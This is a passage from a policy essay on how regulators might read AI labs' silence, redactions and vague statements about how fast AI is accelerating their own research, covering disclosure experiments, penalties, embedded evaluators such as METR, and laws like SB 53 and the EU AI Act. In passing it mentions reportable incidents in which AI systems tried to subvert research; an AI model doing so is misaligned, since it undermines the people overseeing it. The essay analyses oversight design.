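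The regulator's task is harder than the students' in one respect, because a regulator usually also has to guess how much evidence exists. Farina and colleagues told the students this, so that any mistakes would come from the students' reasoning.

Two other experiments suggest that publishing one figure can distract from a missing one. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* compares senders who could disclose one attribute with senders who could disclose two. Those with two revealed more unfavourable information because they expected that revealing only one would make receivers suspicious, but receivers didn't become more suspicious. If labs realised this, they could publish a mild survey result and withhold their test scores without worrying much about questions.

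In the market experiment *Strategic Disclosure of Risky Prospects*, sellers disclosed one of a gamble's two possible outcomes. Buyers bid less when they knew the seller had chosen which outcome to show, as economic theory predicts. But they still paid more, relative to what the gamble was worth, when the seller showed the higher outcome.

### Salad dressing, health plans and films

Data from real markets show what people do with their own money, but they make it harder to separate mistaken inferences from other causes.

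Until a law made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s, American food makers were largely free to choose whether to print them. The economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressings before and after the change. Before the law, low-fat dressings carried labels and most high-fat ones did not, roughly as disclosure theory predicts. But once labels were compulsory, the dressings with the most fat lost sales, which suggests that shoppers had not already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles.

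However, this doesn't prove that shoppers misjudged what a missing label meant. Unlabelled dressings varied in fat content. Even a shopper who had correctly guessed the average would have learned from the new labels which dressings had the most fat, and might have switched to another.

Health plans offer weaker evidence about audiences. Deversi and colleagues cite Ginger Jin's 2005 finding that low-quality plans tend not to obtain independent accreditation. That shows which plans stay silent, but not what patients and employers conclude from their silence. Accreditation also takes money and effort, so some decent plans would go without it even if audiences reasoned perfectly.

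Film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first. This is a nearly ideal test of unraveling, because the studio obviously has a film to show and a screening costs little. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied widely released American films of the 2000s. Studios tended to withhold worse films from critics, and these films earned up to about 30% more than films of similar quality that critics had reviewed before release. So at least some filmgoers didn't take the missing reviews as a warning.

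Many filmgoers may not have noticed that reviews were missing. A regulator that had asked a lab for its acceleration factor would notice if it got no answer. It would be less likely to notice the omission if nobody had asked for a figure, or if the lab had left one measurement out of a report of nearly 200 pages.

### Clean restaurants that don't post their grade

In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona introduced hygiene grades from A to D and let restaurants choose whether to disclose them. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson et al., 2018) found that a grade appeared online after only 58% of subsequent inspections. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less often. But among restaurants with an A, those with the best inspection results disclosed less often than those with worse ones.

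Bederson and colleagues considered several explanations and favoured countersignalling, in which the best stay silent because they expect their quality to show in other ways. An average restaurant needs its A to distinguish itself from dirty ones, but an excellent restaurant can rely more on its reputation, and posting an A would group it with restaurants that only just earned theirs. Harbaugh and To, who modelled this behaviour, call it "false modesty". Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith found a similar pattern among business schools, where top schools were the least likely to display their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely.

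The same thing could happen with labs. Suppose a lab's acceleration factor is equally likely to be 1.2, 1.8 or 2.8, and a lab can prove only that its factor is below 2.0. The regulator also gets a hint from the lab's released models, which looks reassuring for 95% of labs at 1.2, 50% of labs at 1.8 and 5% of labs at 2.8. In one equilibrium, only labs at 1.8 publish the certificate:

| Lab's factor | Average estimate if it stays silent | Estimate if it publishes the certificate | What it does |
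|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.35 | 1.8 | Stays silent |
| 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.8 | Publishes |
| 2.8 | 2.65 | cannot publish it | Stays silent |

Half of the silent labs are the slowest and half are the fastest. Their average is 2.0, only slightly above the overall average of 1.93, so silence alone is barely bad news. The regulator relies almost entirely on its hint, estimating a silent lab at 1.28 if the hint is reassuring and 2.72 if it is alarming.

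If labs could prove their exact factors, the lab at 1.2 would do so, since 1.2 is better for it than 1.35. Countersignalling would also be a poor excuse for a lab whose public models were improving unusually fast, because it couldn't expect outsiders to assume it was slow.

### What did forecasters make of the gaps?

Outsiders have had to interpret incomplete acceleration data from Anthropic for at least a year, and several have recorded what they thought. When Anthropic published the Opus 4.5 system card in November 2025, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk noticed "very little evidence ruling out imminent dramatic AI R&D acceleration", according to a post in wunan's thread. Wijk suspected that the card's figures for staff uplift were too high, rather than treating the missing evidence as bad news.

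Something similar happened with Mythos Preview, whose users at Anthropic reported an average uplift of 4x. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubts that the gain was this large. He cites METR's finding that software engineers overestimate their gains, and an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that labour productivity really rose about 1.6x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a real fourfold speedup very unlikely. If it were real, the author's median forecast for an automated coder would move from about four years away to perhaps 1.3 years.

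By the square-root formula, an uplift of 4 means an acceleration factor of 1.5, and an uplift of 1.6 means 1.13. These readers therefore discounted an alarming figure heavily. They had good reason to, since the figure came from an informal survey, but discounting it is the opposite of assuming the worst value consistent with the evidence. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's later figure for code output and concluded that coding agents alone had raised uplift above 2x.

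Anthropic also said that the gains it could identify in Mythos came from human research, not AI assistance. It called its interviews with the staff involved its most direct evidence, but said they were also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. It gave external reviewers more detail. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* looks for other ordinary causes, such as a larger training run, and doesn't treat the missing details as a sign that AI had done the work. A fully sceptical reader would have given more weight to the possibility that AI had helped.

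Then METR published its estimate of roughly 2 in November 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people, including METR's own team, were surprised by it, but gives no count of them. If they had already been assuming the worst, 1.9 would have been unremarkable or even a relief, so their surprise suggests that they hadn't read the earlier gaps as bad news.

There are other explanations. Some readers may have thought that Anthropic had no reliable figure to hide, or that acceleration as high as 2x was hardly possible. People who are surprised are also more likely to write about it. And Anthropic hadn't been completely silent, since it had put the acceleration at "at least 1.5x" six weeks earlier. Mowshowitz thinks people inside the labs had been warning loudly for some time that AI was speeding up, and that others didn't believe them.

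Readers also disagreed about how to interpret METR's redactions. Lorica lists them among the study's limitations, as a reason for caution about a finding that still seemed significant. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence, and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The British committee chair Liam Byrne also asked for the unredacted report. In both cases, someone had marked what was missing, which makes it much easier to ask about.

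### Would a regulator do better?

A regulator has some clear advantages over a student in an urn experiment, since it can take weeks over a decision, hire economists and ask follow-up questions. If half of an agency's staff are as naive as the trusting receivers in Munich, the other half can explain the argument to them. Experts do notice omissions, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's February report.

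Repeated dealings should also help. Both the Munich and the American experiments kept matching people with new partners, so nobody could learn how a particular sender behaved. A regulator deals with the same few labs for years, so it can remember that the indicator was at 1.97 when Anthropic said "not yet by a factor of 2", and read the company's next statement with that in mind.

Feedback is a bigger problem. Receivers in Munich became more sophisticated over 15 rounds, and senders adjusted. Senders with a 5 revealed it 71% of the time in the first five rounds and 93% afterwards. *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown* (King and Wallin, 1991) examines sellers whose buyers couldn't be sure the sellers were informed. A regulator has the same problem. Deversi and colleagues cite King and Wallin among several early experimenters who found full unraveling after enough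 repetition. But buyers in those markets bid against each other, so one who was too trusting could win the auction and immediately lose money. Farina and colleagues instead cite King and Wallin among researchers who found more concealment than theory predicts.

Receivers may stay too optimistic even after plenty of feedback. Farina and colleagues analysed only the last 15 of 30 rounds, after participants had seen the truth many times, and receivers were still too optimistic. A regulator overseeing five labs that each report once a year would need six years to see 30 reports. It would learn the truth behind a silence only if someone like METR later gained access to the lab, and by then the lab's factor might have changed.

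The students also knew exactly what they were guessing and how likely each answer was. METR's estimates of acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. A regulator that inferred 2.5 from a lab's silence would have to choose a method and a prior range, and the lab could dispute both. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) reads the experimental evidence as showing too little scepticism rather than none. Because acceleration estimates are so contestable, a regulator would have many respectable reasons to be slightly less sceptical than it should be.

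Finally, experimenters pay receivers for accuracy, whereas officials have to justify their actions. An official may correctly conclude that a silent lab is probably at 2.7 and still be reluctant to restrict it, because the lab would complain that the government had punished it over a number nobody had measured. Suppose that, to be safe, the official acts on an estimate halfway between 2.0 and what the silence really implies. A third of labs would then stay silent, just as they would if the official had misunderstood the silence, because labs respond to what the official does.

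## What rules would make silence informative?

Rules can change what labs gain by keeping quiet, even if officials never become perfectly sceptical readers. A lab can hide a high acceleration factor when it might plausibly have no figure, when nobody can check what it publishes, when publishing would give away secrets, or when officials hesitate to assume the worst. Rules can help with each of these problems, though some make another problem worse.

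### Requiring labs to measure

If the law requires a lab to measure its acceleration, the lab can't easily claim that it never did. The rule would have to name the measurement, or each lab would choose the method that made it look slowest. Chan and colleagues describe fourteen metrics that labs could track, and assess how feasible each one is and how sensitive the results would be. Six of them are:

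| What the lab would report | Feasibility | Sensitivity | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its models' scores on AI research tasks | High | Low | Tests leave out the messier parts of research |
| The yearly fall in compute needed to reach a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | It doesn't show what caused the fall |
| Staff estimates of their own speedup | High | Low | People misjudge their own speed |
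| How researchers divide their time, from tracking software | Moderate | Low to moderate | Hours spent are a poor guide to work done |
| The number, seniority and performance of its researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| AI's part in big decisions, such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High | Staff may play down AI's role |

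The other eight include how a lab divides its compute between activities, and how much of its research budget goes on compute.

The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score is the closest measure of the acceleration factor. Suppose this compute used to fall by two-thirds a year, making algorithms three times as efficient, and now falls by eight-ninths, making them nine times as efficient. One year now brings as much improvement as two years did before, so algorithms are improving twice as fast. If training compute still triples each year, the acceleration factor is 1.5. A lab could estimate this from tests and training runs it has already done, though Chan and colleagues warn that an accurate estimate could require training extra models that the lab would never use.

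Even if 99% of labs comply with a rule, 9% of those with a figure can still stay silent and be mistaken for the few that don't have one. A lab with a bad result might also say that its measurement was inconclusive. The rule should therefore require labs to file whatever the prescribed method produces by a fixed date, even if that is a very wide range or a failed run. A lab that files nothing has then broken the rule, so the regulator can act without inferring anything from its silence.

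### Can labs game the figures?

A model's test scores depend on the tools it has and how many attempts it gets, so a lab that wants to look slow could test its newest model with poor software around it. With released models, labs also have a reason to report high scores, because they want to impress customers. Chan and colleagues expect labs with strong results to share them voluntarily. But labs can most easily understate the abilities of an unreleased model, because there are no customers to impress and outsiders can't test it.

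A law could fix the small sample and the framing that METR criticised in Anthropic's February survey, but it couldn't make people better judges of their own speed. Surveys can also miss gains when researchers stop thinking of an automated task as part of their job.

The best defence is to ask for several figures that would be hard to distort together. Compute figures, for example, can be checked against chip invoices and usage records. If a lab reports modest test scores while a growing share of its compute goes to running its own AI agents, the regulator can ask what the agents are doing. A change in a figure may have an innocent explanation. Compute's share of research spending would rise if chips became more expensive, even if no work had been automated.

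### A signed statement that there is no figure

A lab that has no figure for its AI research acceleration currently can't prove that, so a lab that does have one can stay silent and be taken for a lab that doesn't. A law could require every lab either to file its figure or to have a senior executive sign a statement that none exists, with penalties for signing falsely. American law has required something similar for company accounts since 2002. Chief executives of listed companies must personally certify financial reports, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime.

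Five of the ten labs from earlier have a figure. When labs could only publish or stay silent, the regulator estimated every silent lab at 2.21. If no lab dares to sign falsely, the five without a figure sign, and the regulator estimates them at 2.0, their true average. It then knows that any lab that neither publishes nor signs has a figure, so the original unraveling argument applies. The lab at 2.5 publishes to avoid an estimate of 2.75, and only the lab at 3.0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

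The statement would have to define "figure" broadly. A lab might have a capability index and the dates of its models but never have compared recent growth with earlier growth, so its executive could truthfully sign that it had never calculated an acceleration factor. The form should therefore also ask about drafts, forecasts and outside estimates, and list the records from which someone could calculate a figure. Anthropic, for example, could not sign such a statement, because White told the British committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, which include an estimate of about twice the earlier rate.

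A signature helps only if lying is risky. Staff can leak and auditors can find old spreadsheets, but a lab at 3.0 may still decide that lying is worth the risk.

### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose *p* is 0.9, so the regulator is 90% sure any given lab has a figure. A lab that hides its figure faces a penalty if someone finds out, and labs without a figure face no penalty. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. We measure it in points of the regulator's estimate to compare it with what the lab gains by hiding, so a penalty of 0.4 hurts the lab as much as an estimate 0.4 higher.

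A lab at the cutoff does equally well by publishing or hiding. Publishing gives it an estimate of *c*, while hiding gives it the estimate of a silent lab plus the penalty. Solving for *c* as before gives:

| Expected penalty | Cutoff | Informed labs that withhold | Estimate of a silent lab | Silent labs that are hiding a figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.52 | 24% | 2.52 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 2.61 | 19% | 2.51 | 64% |
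| 0.4 | 2.81 | 9% | 2.41 | 46% |
| 1.0 | 3.00 | none | 2.00 | none |

A penalty of 1.0 is enough because no lab can gain more than that by hiding its figure if all other labs that have one publish. The only silent labs would then be those without a figure, and the regulator would estimate them at their average, 2.0. A lab at 3.0 that stayed silent would look one point slower than it is, and the penalty would cancel that gain. Slower labs would gain less from silence, so they would publish too. The same penalty works for any value of *p* below 1, because the regulator would estimate silent labs at 2.0 however many there were.

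As the penalty rises, silence becomes less alarming. At a penalty of 1.0, silence shows only that the lab hasn't measured, and the regulator learns about the fast labs from what they publish. Labs that have no figure also benefit, because the regulator's estimate for them falls from 2.52 to 2.0.

If discovery is unlikely, the actual penalty has to be much larger than the expected one. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, an expected penalty of 1.0 requires an actual penalty of 4.0. If a lab would pay $200 million to look one point slower, the fine would have to be $800 million.

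The effect of a penalty for nondisclosure depends on how the law calculates it. In Dye's *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, a seller caught hiding bad news pays damages in proportion to how much the buyer overpaid. Surprisingly, larger damages lead to less disclosure over a wide range.

Making sellers pay damages for hiding bad news can lead more of them to hide it, for two reasons. First, damages hardly deter the sellers who are closest to disclosing, because a seller who has misled the buyer only slightly owes very little. Those who would have hidden their news anyway still profit from hiding it as long as the expected damages are smaller than the overpayment. Second, buyers know that they may receive damages, so they pay more for an asset whose seller stays silent. This makes silence more attractive, and sellers whose news is only moderately bad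 start to hide it as well.

For labs, suppose that the expected damages are half the amount by which a lab has misled the regulator. If the money goes elsewhere and the regulator ignores it, the cutoff stays at 2.52. If the regulator counts the money as compensation and goes easier on silent labs, the cutoff drops to 2.40, and the share of informed labs that withhold rises from 24% to 30%. A flat penalty avoids this, because a lab that has barely misled anyone pays as much as one that has badly misled everyone. Proportional damages can work too, but they have to exceed the lab's whole gain on average. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, that means more than five times the gain. (Investors who sue over hidden information usually recover much less than they lost.)

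Dye does find that proportional damages have one benefit. Sellers put more effort into their asset beforehand, because a better asset is less likely to leave them with something to hide. A lab facing penalties might similarly try harder to keep its acceleration at a level it would be willing to report.

### A duty to publish can discourage measuring

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but labs choose whether to measure, and a duty to publish affects that choice.

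With no penalties and *p* at 0.9, a lab that hasn't measured gets an estimate of 2.52. If it measures, it can publish a figure below 2.52 and hide a higher one, which lowers its estimate by 0.58 points on average, to 1.94. Under a perfectly enforced duty to publish, a lab that measures gets its true figure, which averages 2.0, and a lab that doesn't measure also gets 2.0. Measuring then gains the lab nothing, so a lab that cares only about the regulator won't pay to do it.

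A lab that suspects it is fast has a stronger reason not to measure its speed. If its managers guess that the figure is 2.6, measuring would probably raise the regulator's estimate from 2.0 to about 2.6. But if many labs avoid measuring for this reason, those without a figure will be faster than average. The regulator should then treat even a truthful statement that no figure exists as some evidence that the lab is fast.

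Steven Shavell examined this problem in a 1994 paper on information that people acquire before a sale. A seller who may withhold bad results has more reason to look for information than one who must reveal everything. Ding, Friehe and Schulte (2026) studied how mandatory and voluntary disclosure of product risks affect whether firms test.

The problem is probably smaller for frontier labs than the calculation suggests, because they need much of the data, such as model test results and chip records, to run their own research. But a lab could keep all those records and never calculate an acceleration factor from them. A duty to publish should therefore come with a duty to measure, or at least with a right for the regulator to take the records and calculate the factor itself.

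Another solution is to penalize labs that don't measure. If the regulator assumed a value of 2.5 for every lab without a published figure, a lab that measured and published would lower the regulator's estimate by half a point on average, to 2.0. Labs would then have a reason to measure even if they could not hide the result.

### Reading vagueness at its worst

A regulator could put the burden of proof on labs by announcing in advance that it will treat a lab as being at 3.0 until the lab shows otherwise, and that it will read "below 2.5" as 2.5. Under this rule, Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would have counted as 2.0.

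This rule deals with several weaknesses of the sceptical inference. It doesn't depend on how well each official reasons about silence. Because the rule is published, a lab restricted for staying silent can't as easily complain that it is being punished over a number nobody measured. The regulator also doesn't need to know the highest possible acceleration, because the rule sets a ceiling. A silent lab that is really at 3.5 would still look half a point slower, but it would face the rules for a lab at 3.0.

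Assuming 3.0 for every silent lab penalizes those that really have no figure, because it overstates their average of 2.0 by a full point. A lower assumption, such as 2.5, is fairer to them but lets the quarter of informed labs with figures above 2.5 stay silent. The higher assumption is easier to defend if labs can avoid it with an inexpensive study. A frontier lab could easily afford one like METR's, though a small developer might need help or an exemption.

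Uncertain figures are harder to handle. If the regulator always used the top of the 95% interval, it would put Anthropic at 2.8, although METR's best estimate was about 2. This rule would also tempt labs to report ranges that were too narrow. But if the regulator used only the central figure, it would treat a lab at 1.97 quite differently from one at 2.03, although no existing method can tell them apart.

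A better rule would be based on how confident the lab can be that it is below the threshold. Suppose a lab must show a 90% chance of being below 2.0, and its estimate has about a two-thirds chance of being within 0.25 of the truth. With bell-shaped errors, its central estimate would have to be 1.68 or lower. If the lab measured twice as precisely, that limit would rise to 1.84. Labs would then have a reason to measure better, but the law would have to prescribe how to calculate the error. Otherwise, a lab could gain just as much by overstating its precision.

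A single threshold lets fast labs hide among slow ones, so the regulator can also replace it with a series of smaller steps. If requirements such as logging, outside review and delays started at 1.2 and grew with each additional 0.1, most labs would gain by proving a lower figure. Measurement errors would do less damage, since a lab wrongly placed at 2.0 instead of 1.9 would face only slightly stricter rules.

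### Evaluators who can say that a redaction mattered

Outside evaluators can check a lab's figure and reveal that the lab has one. They can do both even if the lab insists on redactions, as long as they are allowed to say how much the missing evidence mattered.

At Anthropic, METR had the right to say whether redactions had removed important evidence, and it used that right to warn readers that most of its best evidence was missing. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR made a much more reassuring statement that, except where noted, none of the four companies had made further redactions important to its conclusions. Such statements are informative because METR was free to make either one.

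An evaluator's silence about omissions is less useful. In its updated review of Anthropic's February report, METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence but did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate, so a regulator couldn't take the lack of an objection as approval of the omission.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

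Anthropic's arrangement therefore gives one evaluator a broad view, while OpenAI's gives several evaluators defined tasks. A regulator interested in acceleration needs to know whether OpenAI's agreed scopes include the pace of research. If they don't, all four evaluators could publish freely and still have nothing to report about it. Requests for delay are another possible weakness, since a lab could use one to stay silent while a decision was pending. The evaluator could reduce this risk by announcing at once that the report was finished and when the delay would end.

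Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot do this job. The essay appeared in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let embedded evaluators in but before the company announced the October terms. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke, and isn't really independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

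METR has published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic, including that the February report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. That is some evidence that social ties haven't silenced METR, though outsiders can't know what it might have written without them. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a lab that invites evaluators in at 1.9 could send them away at 2.8. Their departure would be a strong warning, but it would come when the regulator most needed their evidence. A law could remove that option by giving evaluators a right of access and letting someone other than the lab choose and pay them.

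### Telling the government in confidence

Any rule that forces labs to publish details can help their rivals, and so may speed up the race the regulator is worried about. A confidential report to the government avoids most of this harm. In the earlier example where every lab had a figure, 50% of labs stayed silent when publishing meant a loss of 0.5. If a private channel cut that loss to 0.05, only 5% would stay silent.

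Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting. They suggest four promising metrics: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, and the two measures of compute mentioned earlier. They also suggest that reports could give industry-wide totals. These would protect individual labs, but not completely. If five labs reported and the government published their average, each lab could use its own figure to work out the average of the other four. A regulator that received only totals would also not know which lab to restrict.

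In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel leads advanced labs to split their warnings between it and the public channel, and rivals respond to each public warning less often. But the public then has more trouble interpreting a lab's silence, because the lab may have told the government everything. An official list of which labs had filed, and on which measures, would solve much of this problem without revealing any figures.

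The fastest labs can still refuse to disclose through voluntary channels, even though commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse when the disclosure is private. A legislature or agency can compel a lab to hand over what it has. Mowshowitz supports a subpoena from Congress, which became more realistic after the November 2026 elections because Democrats will control both houses from January. A subpoena works well for finding hidden figures because a lab has to produce the documents or claim that none exist, and a false answer can be a crime. But a subpoena can't uncover a measurement that nobody made, and Congress has to know roughly what to ask for. Congress can also publish what it receives, so a lab would have good reason to prefer disclosing to an agency with a legal duty to keep trade secrets confidential.

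### What existing laws ask for

None of the main laws on frontier AI, as legislators adopted them, requires a lab to report its acceleration factor.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of the risks from internal use. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as mass casualties, and it covers faster research only as a possible cause of those outcomes. A lab can therefore comply without calculating how fast its research is going. If a lab includes an acceleration threshold in its framework, the law requires it to follow that framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to leave the threshold out.

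SB 53 is stronger on redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets from the documents it must publish, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the unredacted original for five years. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which should make false statements riskier. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If the chance of discovery is one in four, the expected fine is at most $250,000, which would deter a lab only if looking a full point slower were worth no more than that to it.

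New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect in January 2027. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering research acceleration. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories should consider a model's ability to automate AI research, among other capabilities, when they look for risks. They send reports on their models to the EU's AI Office and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. Officials learn something from this about what a model can do and what may come next,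 but how much a lab's research speeds up depends on how it uses the model.

The AI Act has larger penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand specific information from model providers. It can fine a company that refuses, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. A fine that size might make a false denial unprofitable if the Commission asked for an acceleration figure and had a fair chance of catching a lie. But the Act doesn't cover research and development on a model before it goes on the market, so a lab could dispute questions about a model that only its own staff use.

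Federal progress in the United States has been mostly voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Donald Trump and six AI companies made an agreement in September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. A voluntary agreement adds no penalty for withholding a figure, but it may make a refusal more conspicuous if a company agrees to audits and then turns the auditors away.

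### Amodei's proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that Democrats could pass an AI bill once they control Congress, but the White House might not welcome it.

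None of the five principles requires labs to publish an acceleration factor, but embedded evaluators could find the figure. If the law required every frontier lab to have them, a fast lab could no longer avoid scrutiny by declining to invite anyone. Much would depend on who chooses the evaluators, what a lab may redact and whether the evaluators may tell the government what they can't publish.

The speed limit would make a lab wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. The company is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

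If the wait applied to every new frontier model, it would not depend on a lab's reported acceleration, so labs would have no reason to hide their figures to avoid it. Slow labs might reasonably resent waiting as long as fast ones. If the wait applied only to much stronger models, someone would have to decide which models qualified, and labs would have a reason to make a new model look like a small step. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, as Lorica points out. Both decisions would depend on evidence from inside the labs, so this kind of speed limit would need rules on measurement and disclosure to work.
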